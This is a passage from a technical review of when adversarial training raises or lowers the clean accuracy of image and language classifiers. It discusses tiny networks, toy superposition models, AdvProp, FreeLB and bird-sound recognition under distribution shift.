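None of these calculations implies that adversarial training would do better. It minimises the same cross-entropy through the same two units, but on altered pictures. The attack might discourage arrangements that place pictures close to the wrong class, but it might equally push uncertain pictures towards the centre of the circle, where no label scores much higher than the others.

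### What regularisers do to very small networks

If very small networks mainly underfit, ordinary regularisers should lower their accuracy. *Network Augmentation for Tiny Deep Learning* (Cai et al., 2021) tested this on ImageNet by comparing MobileNetV2-Tiny, which has 0.75 million weights, with ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million. The regularisers included Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels; AutoAugment, which distorts pictures according to a learned policy; and DropBlock, which switches off patches of a layer's activations.

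| Regulariser | Change in accuracy, ResNet-50 | Change in accuracy, MobileNetV2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +1.1 points | −0.7 points |
| AutoAugment | +0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| DropBlock | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |

Weaker versions did less harm but never helped. Mixup at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and dropout lowered it by 0.7 points even when it switched off only a tenth of the units. If adversarial training acted like these methods, it should lower the accuracy of any network that is too small for its data.

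Other results from the same experiments complicate this. Removing the usual data augmentation lowered the tiny network's accuracy from 51.7% to 50.8%, and reducing the weight penalty also lowered it slightly. An underfitting network can therefore benefit from some regularisation. The baseline already included the regularisation that helped, and adding more made the network worse.

Cai and colleagues also provide the best evidence that standard training does not find the best fit a small network can reach. They argue that limited capacity makes such networks more likely to get stuck in poor minima. Training for 600 epochs instead of 150 raised accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.1%, while their method, NetAug, reached 53.3% in 150 epochs. NetAug places the tiny network inside a wider one that shares its weights, adds the gradient from a wider version to the tiny network's own gradient at each step,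 and discards the extra units after training. It raised both training and validation accuracy, so the network found a better fit within the same architecture.

The later *NetBooster* (2023) also trains a tiny network by temporarily enlarging it, and agrees that data augmentation and regularisation cannot bring out the full accuracy of tiny networks because these networks underfit. *NetDistiller* (2023) treats the tiny network as part of a larger one that also acts as its teacher, and reports accuracy 2.3 points higher than NetAug's on a small MobileNetV3.

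Standard training can therefore leave a small network short of the accuracy its architecture allows, as the underfitting explanation requires. But these methods recover only a few points, and they do it by giving the network extra capacity or guidance during training, whereas an attack provides neither and makes each training image harder.

The harm from regularisers also depends on the task, because a network with very few weights can still have enough for an easy one. In *ThriftyNets* (2020), heavier augmentation made very little difference to a network with 40,000 weights. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AutoAugment and Cutout, which blanks out a square of each picture, raised the accuracy of a network with only 20,000 weights from 96.59% to 97.25%.

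Dropout is a regulariser, but it can improve the fit of underfitting networks when applied only early in training. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) tested this on ImageNet models of 5 to 20 million weights, including a small vision transformer. Training loss fell and test accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points, whereas dropout throughout training made both worse. According to the proposed explanation, summarised in *STLM Engineering Report* (2024), gradients from small batches vary widely early in training and differ from the gradient over the whole training set, and dropout reduces that variation.

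Adversarial training might help a narrow transformer in a similar way, but Liu and colleagues found that attacks make gradients change more abruptly as the weights move, which is hard to reconcile with steadier updates. A gain of half a point is also only about a fiftieth of the 24 points that adversarial training added at two units.

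## The feature explanation: what a bottleneck keeps under attack

A third explanation concerns interference between features, which occurs when a narrow layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Adversarial training may discard the fragile features, and with less interference among the rest, the network might make fewer mistakes even on unperturbed images. Experiments with small artificial models support the first part of this explanation, at least for models with limited capacity. But there is hardly any evidence that having fewer features raises clean accuracy.

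### Many features in a few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the model that much of this research uses. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

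$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of offsets. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$. The model stores a feature fully when its column has length 1 and has dropped it when the length is 0.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

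$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. In this linear version, storing more features than there are units never lowers the loss. The ReLU changes that by setting negative outputs to zero. If two features point in opposite directions, either one alone pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. Errors remain only on inputs where both features are active.

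What the model stores therefore depends on how often features are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained it with two hidden units on five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

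The trade-off can be calculated for one hidden unit and two equally important features, each active with probability p. Storing both in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and no offsets, gives an average squared error of p²/3. Dropping one and always guessing its average value gives p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times as much error as storing both with interference.

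### The cheapest way to confuse two classes

Stevinson and colleagues worked out what interference offers an attacker. In their toy classifier, an encoder matrix $W_e$ compresses the evidence for each class into the hidden units, and the score of class c is $w_c\cdot h$, where $w_c$ is that class's direction. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of a target class t relative to the correct class s, using a change δ of limited ℓ2 length. Their proposition gives the best choice:

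$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

Adding δ to the input moves the hidden units by $W_e\delta$, so the difference between the two scores grows by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$. For a δ of fixed length, this increase is largest when δ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$. Each entry of that vector measures how much one input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. An attacker can therefore use evidence for an unrelated class whenever its direction overlaps with that difference.

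A small example shows why storing more classes than units makes attacks easier. Suppose two units store four classes, with cat pointing right, ship left, dog up and frog down. The cat score is then the evidence for cat minus the evidence for ship, and the dog score is the evidence for dog minus the evidence for frog.

| | Cat evidence | Dog evidence | Ship evidence | Frog evidence | Cat score | Dog score |
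|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| After the attack | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Moving each number by 0.1 makes the scores equal, and any slightly larger change produces the label "dog", although the evidence for cat is still clearly the strongest. With four units, one for each class, the ship and frog evidence would not affect this comparison. The attacker would have to move the cat and dog evidence by 0.2 each, and by then the input would no longer be clearly a cat. The overlap halves the ℓ∞ budget the attacker needs, so the network's label can change while the correct label is still "cat".

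The attacks that PGD found in the toy classifiers closely matched those the proposition predicts. The average cosine between the actual and predicted attack directions was 0.97 with six classes in two units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units. With as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Packing more classes into each unit made the classifiers less robust. Going from two classes per unit to four lowered robust accuracy from 75.8% to 11.1% with two units, and from 87.2% to 33.5% with five units.

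In the image transformers, the overlap between class directions explains the pattern of an attack's effects much better than its success. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps with attacks' effects on the scores of classes other than the source and target, and found a correlation of 0.89 with a two-unit bottleneck and 0.16 with ten units. Yet the attacks did about as much damage at every width, leaving about 20% of clean accuracy at two units and about 15% at ten. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap but gave no protection, so much of the transformers' weakness probably arises before the bottleneck.

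### What adversarial training discards

Adversarial training made the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis store fewer features per unit. These networks follow the model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active and allowed the attack an ℓ2 change of 10% of the input's length. As a measure of superposition they took

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

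which is the sum of the squared column lengths divided by the number of hidden units, or roughly the number of stored features per unit. In one pair of models that they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high after standard training as after adversarial training. The comparison covers superposition and vulnerability, and not the loss on clean inputs.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, examines which features disappear. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. At each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At 88% and 90%, the standard-trained model dropped none.

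A calculation with a single feature explains why the cut is so sharp. Let the feature have the value x, and let the model reproduce a fraction g of whatever it receives. If an attacker can shift the feature by ε, the worst squared error is

$$\big((1-g)\,|x|+g\,\varepsilon\big)^2$$

The expression inside the brackets is linear in g, so the best g is at one end of its range. The model should reproduce the feature fully if ε is smaller than |x| and drop it if ε is larger. The same all-or-nothing switch appears in adversarially trained linear regression. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, as Elimadi did, makes the switch gradual, and the model drops the feature entirely only when ε is more than twice |x|.

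In Elimadi's data, the weak and strong features fall clearly on opposite sides of this threshold. According to his data-generation code, at 80% sparsity active weak features lie between 0.16 and 0.2 and active strong ones between 4.8 and 6. The average input has a length of about 13, which gives the attacker a budget of about 1.3. That is more than six times the largest weak feature but less than a third of the smallest active strong one. The estimate is rough because a real attack divides its budget among all the features.

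Elimadi reports no clean loss, but the code lets us estimate how much variance the model loses. All 100 features have the same distribution before scaling, so their variances after scaling are proportional to the squares of their multipliers. The weak features contribute 70 × 0.2² = 2.8 and the strong ones 30 × 6² = 1,080. A model that replaces the weak features with their averages loses only about 0.26% of the total variance. The features that adversarial training discarded were fragile and also nearly worthless for reducing the clean loss, but fragile features in photographs may be more useful.

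Some of Elimadi's other results are less secure. He chose the sparsity range because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. He also counted a feature as stored if its column was at least 0.01 long, so a feature that a standard-trained model barely represents could count as stored. He reports that the dropped features interfered more than the kept ones, but his formula for interference sums over the 20 hidden units instead of the 100 features, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

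Adversarial training is unlikely to improve clean performance in toy models like these by making them drop features. The experimenter can generate as much data as the model needs, and success is measured by the training loss itself, which rules out two of the three ways standard training can do worse on clean data. If an adversarially trained toy model had a lower clean loss than a standard one, standard training must have stopped short of the minimum. Toy models also have to reconstruct every input feature, while image classifiers do not.

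### Narrow networks lose features and wide ones gain them

Bereska and colleagues disagree with Gorton and Lewis about the general rule, because they found that adversarial training reduced the number of features only in networks that were small for their task. To count features, they calculate the share $p_i$ of a sparse autoencoder's total activation that belongs to each component. The effective number of features is

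$$F=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally active components give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. A rarely used feature therefore adds much less than 1 to F.

In the fully connected MNIST networks with one hidden layer, adversarial training went from reducing the number of features to increasing it somewhere between 32 and 128 units. With 8 or 32 units, the number fell as the PGD budget rose, even with only two classes to separate. In deeper networks, the harder images of Fashion-MNIST shifted the effect towards fewer features.

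In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training hardly changed the total number of effective features at a quarter of the normal width and greatly increased it at double width. Early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the last two groups of layers gained up to four times as many. These late-layer gains disappeared at quarter width. If the bottlenecked transformer followed this pattern, its early layers might discard features even though they are full-sized, and the narrow layer at the end would have no room to add any.

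The toy model result of Gorton and Lewis is consistent with the view of Bereska and colleagues, who would also expect the model to lose features because it has five for every hidden unit and is short of capacity. The ResNet-18 results are harder to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition.

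That is an indirect measure, and the task was also harder, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies that a network of the same size should be more likely to lose features on ImageNet. There is also some doubt about which network Gorton and Lewis examined, because the layer widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, belong to ResNet-50. Applying one measure to both datasets would help settle the question.

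The autoencoder method of Bereska and colleagues would need changes to work on the two-unit bottleneck. Their autoencoders have four components per unit, so the count for a two-unit layer could not exceed eight, fewer than the ten classes. Bereska and colleagues also warn that absolute counts depend on the size of the autoencoder, and they recommend comparing only networks measured the same way.

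Two other experiments by Bereska and colleagues show that losing features can accompany either lower or higher accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the first, small networks learned a parity task (deciding whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even) with different amounts of dropout. More dropout lowered the effective number of features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks, and accuracy fell too. In the second, a network learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. Its feature count dropped sharply just as it found a simpler rule and began to answer unseen pairs correctly.

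### When fewer features would mean fewer mistakes

An invented example shows how dropping a fragile feature could affect clean accuracy. Suppose the feature separates two similar classes that make up 10% of the pictures. The network gets 90% of those pictures right with the feature and only 50% without it. It gets all the other pictures right unless interference from the feature causes an error. In a narrow layer, suppose this happens on 2% of the other training pictures and 8% of the other new ones, because the network has learned to work around the interference only on pictures it has seen. In a wide layer, the feature has its own dimension and interferes with nothing.

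| Invented example | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer, training pictures | 97.2% | 95.0% | −2.2 points |
| Narrow layer, new pictures | 91.8% | 95.0% | +3.2 points |
| Wide layer, new pictures | 99.0% | 95.0% | −4.0 points |

Standard training keeps the feature in the narrow layer because it improves accuracy on the training images. If the feature is fragile enough, adversarial training drops it, and clean accuracy on new images rises. Dropping the same feature in the wide layer lowers clean accuracy by four points. The effect on clean accuracy therefore changes sign with width, as it did in the bottlenecked transformer.

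The gain depends on the feature misleading the network on more of the other new pictures (8%) than of the other training pictures (2%). If the rate were 2% on the new pictures too, dropping the feature would lower accuracy by 2.2 points even in the narrow layer. If it were 8% on the training pictures, standard training would probably have dropped the feature already, unless the loss was a poor guide to accuracy or training had stalled. Like the earlier example of one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, this is a case of overfitting, so it can't explain the transformer's gain if adversarial training also improved the fit to the training pictures.

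Discarding a fragile feature lowers clean accuracy when the feature causes little interference and helps with many pictures. If the only clue separating cats from dogs were a texture that the attack can reverse, discarding it would lower clean accuracy as much as merging the two classes, however wide the layer is.

### A check in trained classifiers

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) provides a partial check on real images. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne trained 45 networks adversarially on 1,000 MNIST digits, using three kinds of single-step attack, five budgets and three random seeds, and trained three more on clean digits. All 48 had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In each network, they measured how far an attack moved an image's representation in the 64-unit layer, relative to the typical distance between two clean images.

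Adversarial training made the representations steadier. In all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget, they moved no further than in the standard-trained networks. Under FGSM with the largest budget, the displacement was 0.414 after standard training and 0.206 after training on FGSM examples. Ismalej and colleagues describe clean accuracy as stable in every group except the one trained on FGSM, because training on a single-step attack with a large budget can become unstable. This suggests that steadier representations do not improve clean accuracy by themselves, since the networks trained on FGSM should then have benefited most.

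This is weak evidence against the feature explanation. The networks had 64 units for ten classes, so features had little need to share directions, and a gain from reduced interference was unlikely. Ismalej and colleagues also did not count features. They measured displacement after reducing the activations to three dimensions with a method designed for visualising how networks change during training, and this reduction may distort distances. Their results do suggest that a steadier representation does not guarantee better clean accuracy.

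### Ten classes in a plane

The two-unit transformer can't simply discard features at its bottleneck, because the final layer needs a direction for each of the ten classes. If those directions are evenly spaced, they overlap as much after adversarial training as before. Any improvement would therefore have to come from earlier layers sending a cleaner signal into the bottleneck.

A cleaner signal matters most when the layer is very narrow. With two units and ten evenly spaced class directions, an activation can stray only 18 degrees from its class direction before another class scores higher. With three units, the directions can be about 66 degrees apart, so the tolerance is about 33 degrees. With ten units, it exceeds 45 degrees. The same scatter in the activations therefore causes far more errors at two units than at ten.

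If the scatter is normally distributed around each class direction, an accuracy of 54% at two units corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 degrees, and 78% to about 15 degrees. An attack pushes activations towards neighbouring classes, so training against it should favour layers that place each picture near the middle of its sector. Discarding fragile features would be one way to do this. Real errors are less regular, since the network confuses cats with dogs more often than with ships, so the calculation is only a rough estimate of how much the scatter would have to shrink.

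Stevinson and colleagues' training recipe suggests a simpler source of interference in their transformers. Superposition works best when few features are active at once, but the recipe included Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and blends the labels, so many training images contained two classes. When an image evenly blends two classes that lie in opposite directions on the circle, the directions cancel, the best activation is zero, and all ten labels become equally likely, with a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A ten-unit layer can represent both classes at once and bring the loss close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

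If Second Look Research blended images in standard training but not in its PGD runs, the lack of blending could account for part of the gain at two units, whatever happened to the fragile features. But blending can't be the only reason standard training did poorly, because the ResNet-50 of Stevinson and colleagues trained with the same recipe and lost little accuracy at two units.

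## Image and text models whose clean accuracy adversarial training has raised

Like the two-unit transformer, large image and language models have gained clean accuracy from training on attacked inputs, though usually by a percentage point or less and with methods that differ from plain PGD training. The best-documented method for images is still AdvProp (2019), and the main example for text is FreeLB (2019). In 2025, adversarial training also beat standard training in bird-sound recognition, on test recordings that differed a good deal from the training ones.

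### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first confirmed the usual loss of clean accuracy. They used EfficientNets, convolutional networks that range from B0, with 5.3 million weights, to B7. Training B3 on ImageNet with only PGD examples, made with five steps and a budget of 4/255, gave a clean accuracy of 78.2%, against 81.7% for standard training. They then trained on PGD examples for the first 175 epochs and on clean images for the rest. Compared with standard training, B3's clean accuracy came within 0.2 points and B7's was 0.3 points higher.

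Xie and colleagues suspected that attacked images contain something useful, but that networks handle them badly because they differ systematically from clean ones. They blamed batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the mean of each unit's activations over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit's activations average 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. After normalisation, the clean activations average about −0.71 and the attacked ones about +0.71, and the next layer has to handle both groups at once.

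AdvProp (short for adversarial propagation) keeps the groups apart. Its objective is the equal mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with PGD in place of FGSM:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The network has a main and an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers, and clean and attacked images share all its other weights. For each batch, the engineer generates attacked images using the auxiliary set. The clean images then pass through the main set and the attacked images through the auxiliary set, and the engineer adds the two losses. After training, the engineer discards the auxiliary layers.

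In ResNets, this separation determined whether training on attacked images raised or lowered clean accuracy. Across four versions with 50 to 200 layers, training on the same mixture with a single set of normalisation layers lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Xie and colleagues also ran clean images through the auxiliary normalisation layers of trained EfficientNets. B0's accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 73.7%, and B7's from 85.2% to 83.3%. Statistics gathered from attacked images therefore suit clean images badly, especially in the smaller network.

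It is less clear which part of the layer matters. Batch normalisation also learns a scale and a shift for each unit, and AdvProp duplicates those too. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han et al., 2022) cites later work suggesting that separate scales and shifts matter more than separate means and standard deviations.

### The gain by network size

Xie and colleagues trained every EfficientNet at four attack strengths, from one step with a budget of 1/255 to five steps with a budget of 4/255. The table compares the weakest and strongest with standard training. All the networks also used AutoAugment. The figures for standard training are the accuracy without AutoAugment plus its reported benefit.

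| Network | Standard training | AdvProp, ε = 1/255 | AdvProp, ε = 4/255 | Best gain at any of the four strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% | +0.3 points |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% | +0.4 points |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% | +0.2 points |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | +0.2 points |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.3% | +0.3 points |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | +0.6 points |
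| B6 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% | +0.6 points |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.7 points |

Larger networks gain more, though one would expect the opposite if adversarial training mainly helped models short of capacity. B8, a still larger network, gained 0.7 points. Small networks do better with weak attacks. Switching from the strongest attack to the weakest raised B0's accuracy by half a point and lowered B7's by 0.2 points. With the strongest attack, B0 was slightly less accurate than with standard training. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to extract useful information from strong adversarial examples, even with separate statistics.

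The gains for the smaller networks are close to the limit of what the test can measure. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives an accuracy near 77% a standard error of about 0.19 points. The last column also reports the best of four settings, chosen on the test images themselves, which slightly inflates the gains. The gains from B5 upwards are more reliable, because all four attack strengths raised accuracy by at least 0.4 points there. The EfficientNet series enlarges depth, width and image resolution together, so the trend is with overall size and can't be attributed to width.

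In the small B0 network, AdvProp with the strongest attack raised accuracy by 0.3 points without AutoAugment but lowered it by 0.2 when added to AutoAugment. In the larger B7, the same attack raised accuracy by 0.9 points without AutoAugment and 0.7 with it. The two methods seem to provide the same limited benefit in the small network, as two regularisers would.

Separate statistics reduced this competition. When Xie and colleagues added a third set of normalisation layers, giving AutoAugment, attacked and ordinary pictures one set each, B0 reached 77.9%, 0.6 points above standard training and almost the same as B7's gain of 0.7. Part of the size trend may therefore come from how well a network handles mixed data. The comparison favours AdvProp somewhat, though, because the standard-trained networks had no separate layers for AutoAugment pictures.

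These experiments did not test networks much smaller than B0. AutoAugment raised B0's accuracy by 0.5 points, but Cai and colleagues found that it harmed MobileNetV2-Tiny, which has about a seventh as many weights. B0 still had some overfitting to correct. A network too small to fit its training data well would probably gain less accuracy from AdvProp, or lose some.

### Cheaper versions of AdvProp

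AdvProp takes far more computation than standard training. If one pass over N images takes N units of computation, AdvProp takes N for the clean images, KN for a K-step attack and N for training on the attacked images, or 7N with five steps. Mei and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet to test how much of the accuracy gain remains when both methods have the same computing budget.

| Training method | Relative cost | Clean accuracy |
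|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7 | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3 | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, 15 epochs instead of 105 | 1 | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5% |

The one-step attack gave better clean accuracy than the five-step attack with less than half the computation, but the five-step attack gave better accuracy on corrupted images.

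Fast AdvProp gets its 0.3-point gain by attacking only a fifth of the images in each batch and reusing the gradients from the attack to update the weights. It also shortens training to 87 epochs to offset the computation the attacks add. Accuracy fell to 76.0% when a third of the images were attacked and to 75.4% when half were. Mei and colleagues attribute the decline to the shorter training that a larger share requires under a fixed budget. Fast AdvProp gained nothing on ResNet-101 and 0.3 points on ResNet-152, so the original method's trend with network size is hard to see here. When Mei and colleagues combined it with Mixup or CutMix, clean accuracy was only comparable to that of standard training.

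The table has no network given standard training for three or seven times the usual number of epochs, so some of the original gain may come from extra computation. However, standard training can stop improving, or overfit, when it runs longer.

In an early version that reused gradients, training accuracy reached 88.0% on the attacked images and only 73.3% on the clean ones, although attacked images should be harder. The network was exploiting batch normalisation, which lets information about one image leak into the processing of others in the same batch. Shuffling the attacked images between processors removed the leak and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%. Adversarial training can thus lose its regularising effect without the training loss revealing a problem.

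Other researchers have applied AdvProp to object detection, contrastive learning (training without labels by comparing altered views of a picture) and training with very large batches. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes AdvProp as an exception to the usual loss of clean accuracy and lists other reported gains, including some with partly labelled data and some in models that combine images and text.

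### Perturbing word embeddings

A word can't be changed slightly, the way an attacker can change a colour value by 2/255, so researchers perturb the word embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words or word fragments before processing them. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach to Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, who used it in 2017 to improve text classifiers that learn partly from unlabelled data.

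Part of that earlier work was virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. The attacker looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own output, and training penalises the change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. When labels are available, the engineer adds the ordinary loss on clean inputs. SMART, a later method for fine-tuning language models, combines the same kind of penalty with the ordinary loss.

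FreeLB has no separate clean term. If X is the matrix of embeddings for a sentence, its objective is approximately

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in I_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\right]$$

where the region I_t grows with each step but never extends beyond the budget ε. The attack starts from a small random perturbation and takes K steps uphill in the loss. At each step, the engineer records the gradient for the weights as well as for the embeddings, and at the end updates the weights once with the average. Plain PGD training would use only the final, most damaging perturbation. FreeLB trains on the whole path, which begins with an almost harmless copy of the sentence.

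Zhu and colleagues applied FreeLB while fine-tuning pretrained models for the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark. The overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa. BERT-base's test accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC, where it recognises paraphrases.

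On the development data, they ran RoBERTa-large five times per method and compared medians. RTE accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.2 points. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical and has about 8,500 training examples, the score rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, with 393,000 examples, accuracy was 90.6%, against a published 90.2% for standard fine-tuning. The largest gains came on small training sets, which fits the regularisation explanation, since models with hundreds of millions of weights can overfit a few thousand sentences. Gains on science questions were smaller, with accuracy on the harder part of the ARC exam questions rising from 64.4% to 65.4%.

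Even plain PGD sometimes helped when applied to embeddings, though not when applied to ImageNet images. In one comparison of single models, accuracy on RTE was 86.7% after standard fine-tuning, 87.4% after PGD and 89.2% after FreeLB. PGD also raised the CoLA score from 69.9 to 70.8, but on MRPC both adversarial methods scored half a point lower than standard training.

### Why the trade-off looks different for text

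One reason may be that words are discrete. Suppose an attacker can move each word embedding by less than half the distance between the two closest embeddings. Every perturbed embedding then stays closer to its own word than to any other, so a flexible enough model could recover the original words by choosing the nearest ones and answer as if nobody had attacked. The best accuracy under attack then equals the best clean accuracy, so the data do not force a trade-off of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe.

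The budgets appear small enough for this argument to be plausible. In one robustness check, Zhu and colleagues used a budget of 1% of the length of the whole embedding matrix. In a sentence of 100 words whose embeddings have equal length, an attacker who used the whole budget on one word could move it by a tenth of its length. The argument still holds only if the model has enough capacity to undo the perturbation, as in Nakkiran's rounding example.

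Someone defending an image classifier sets the budget according to the attacks they want to withstand and accepts the loss of clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, wanted better clean accuracy, so they could tune the budget like any other setting. They didn't need the network to be robust, and sometimes it wasn't. On CoLA, the median worst-case rise in loss near a sentence was about 0.0006 for the standard model, 0.0128 for the PGD-trained model and 0.0001 for the FreeLB-trained model. The PGD-trained model still had a better clean score than the standard model.

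Pretraining probably matters as well. A fine-tuned language model only has to adapt features it has already learned from a large amount of text. None of these experiments adversarially trained a language model from random weights, so they provide little evidence about whether attacks help a network learn good features from scratch, as the bottlenecked transformer had to do on CIFAR-10.

### Better accuracy on shifted data

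Adversarial training tends to help more when the unattacked test data come from a different source than the training data.

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left in the field, where several species may call at once. The networks received spectrograms, pictures of how the energy at each pitch changes over time. The score, cmAP, measures how well a model ranks the recordings that contain a species above the others, averaged over species. Across seven test sets, adversarial training raised the mean cmAP from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a version that classifies by comparing recordings with learned examples.

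The gain was largest on noisy recordings with many overlapping calls, where the second network's cmAP rose from 0.25 to 0.32. The second network gained nothing on a test set where standard training already reached 0.68. Heinrich and colleagues estimated how far each test set differed from its training data and found that larger differences tended to go with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the attack that raised accuracy most and 0.75 for an attack on the network's internal representation. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

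The recipe keeps a loss on clean inputs and penalises the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs. It also perturbs the network's weights during training, which the standard training in the comparison did not do, so the gain can't be credited to attacked inputs alone. The gain also didn't depend on much robustness. The networks trained with a budget of 0.1 on the spectrogram's scale, but an attack on their outputs with half that budget destroyed more than 99% of their performance.

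AdvProp also helps more on shifted data than on ordinary images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, ten times its gain on ordinary ImageNet. B0's accuracy rose only from 6.7% to 7.1%, so capacity mattered here too. Fast AdvProp gave ResNet-101 no gain on ordinary images but lowered its error score on corrupted ones from 54.7 to 51.7.

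Random damage to the training images doesn't raise clean accuracy either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision transformers on blurred or noisy images made them better at classifying such images but hardly changed their accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet. Despite the paper's title, these distortions were not worst-case, so the experiment is more a control for adversarial training than a test of it.

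### Transfer to a new task

Engineers can also reuse a network for another task by training it on a large dataset, replacing its final layer and fine-tuning some or all of its weights on a smaller dataset. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) calls the resulting clean accuracy on the new task "transfer accuracy". Adversarial training can raise transfer accuracy even when it lowers clean accuracy on the original task. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks often transferred better than standard ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

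Such a transfer result concerns the quality of pretrained features. It does not imply a gain in clean accuracy as this field usually measures it, because the standard-trained network is still better at the task both networks trained on. Xie and colleagues tested a same-task version of transfer by training on attacked images first and clean images later. This helped the larger B7 and slightly hurt the smaller B3, which suggests that small networks benefit less from starting with robust features.

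FreeLB's gains count as gains on the training task, even though it uses pretrained models. Both versions of BERT start from the same weights and are tested on the task they were fine-tuned on. They differ only in whether the embeddings are perturbed during fine-tuning.

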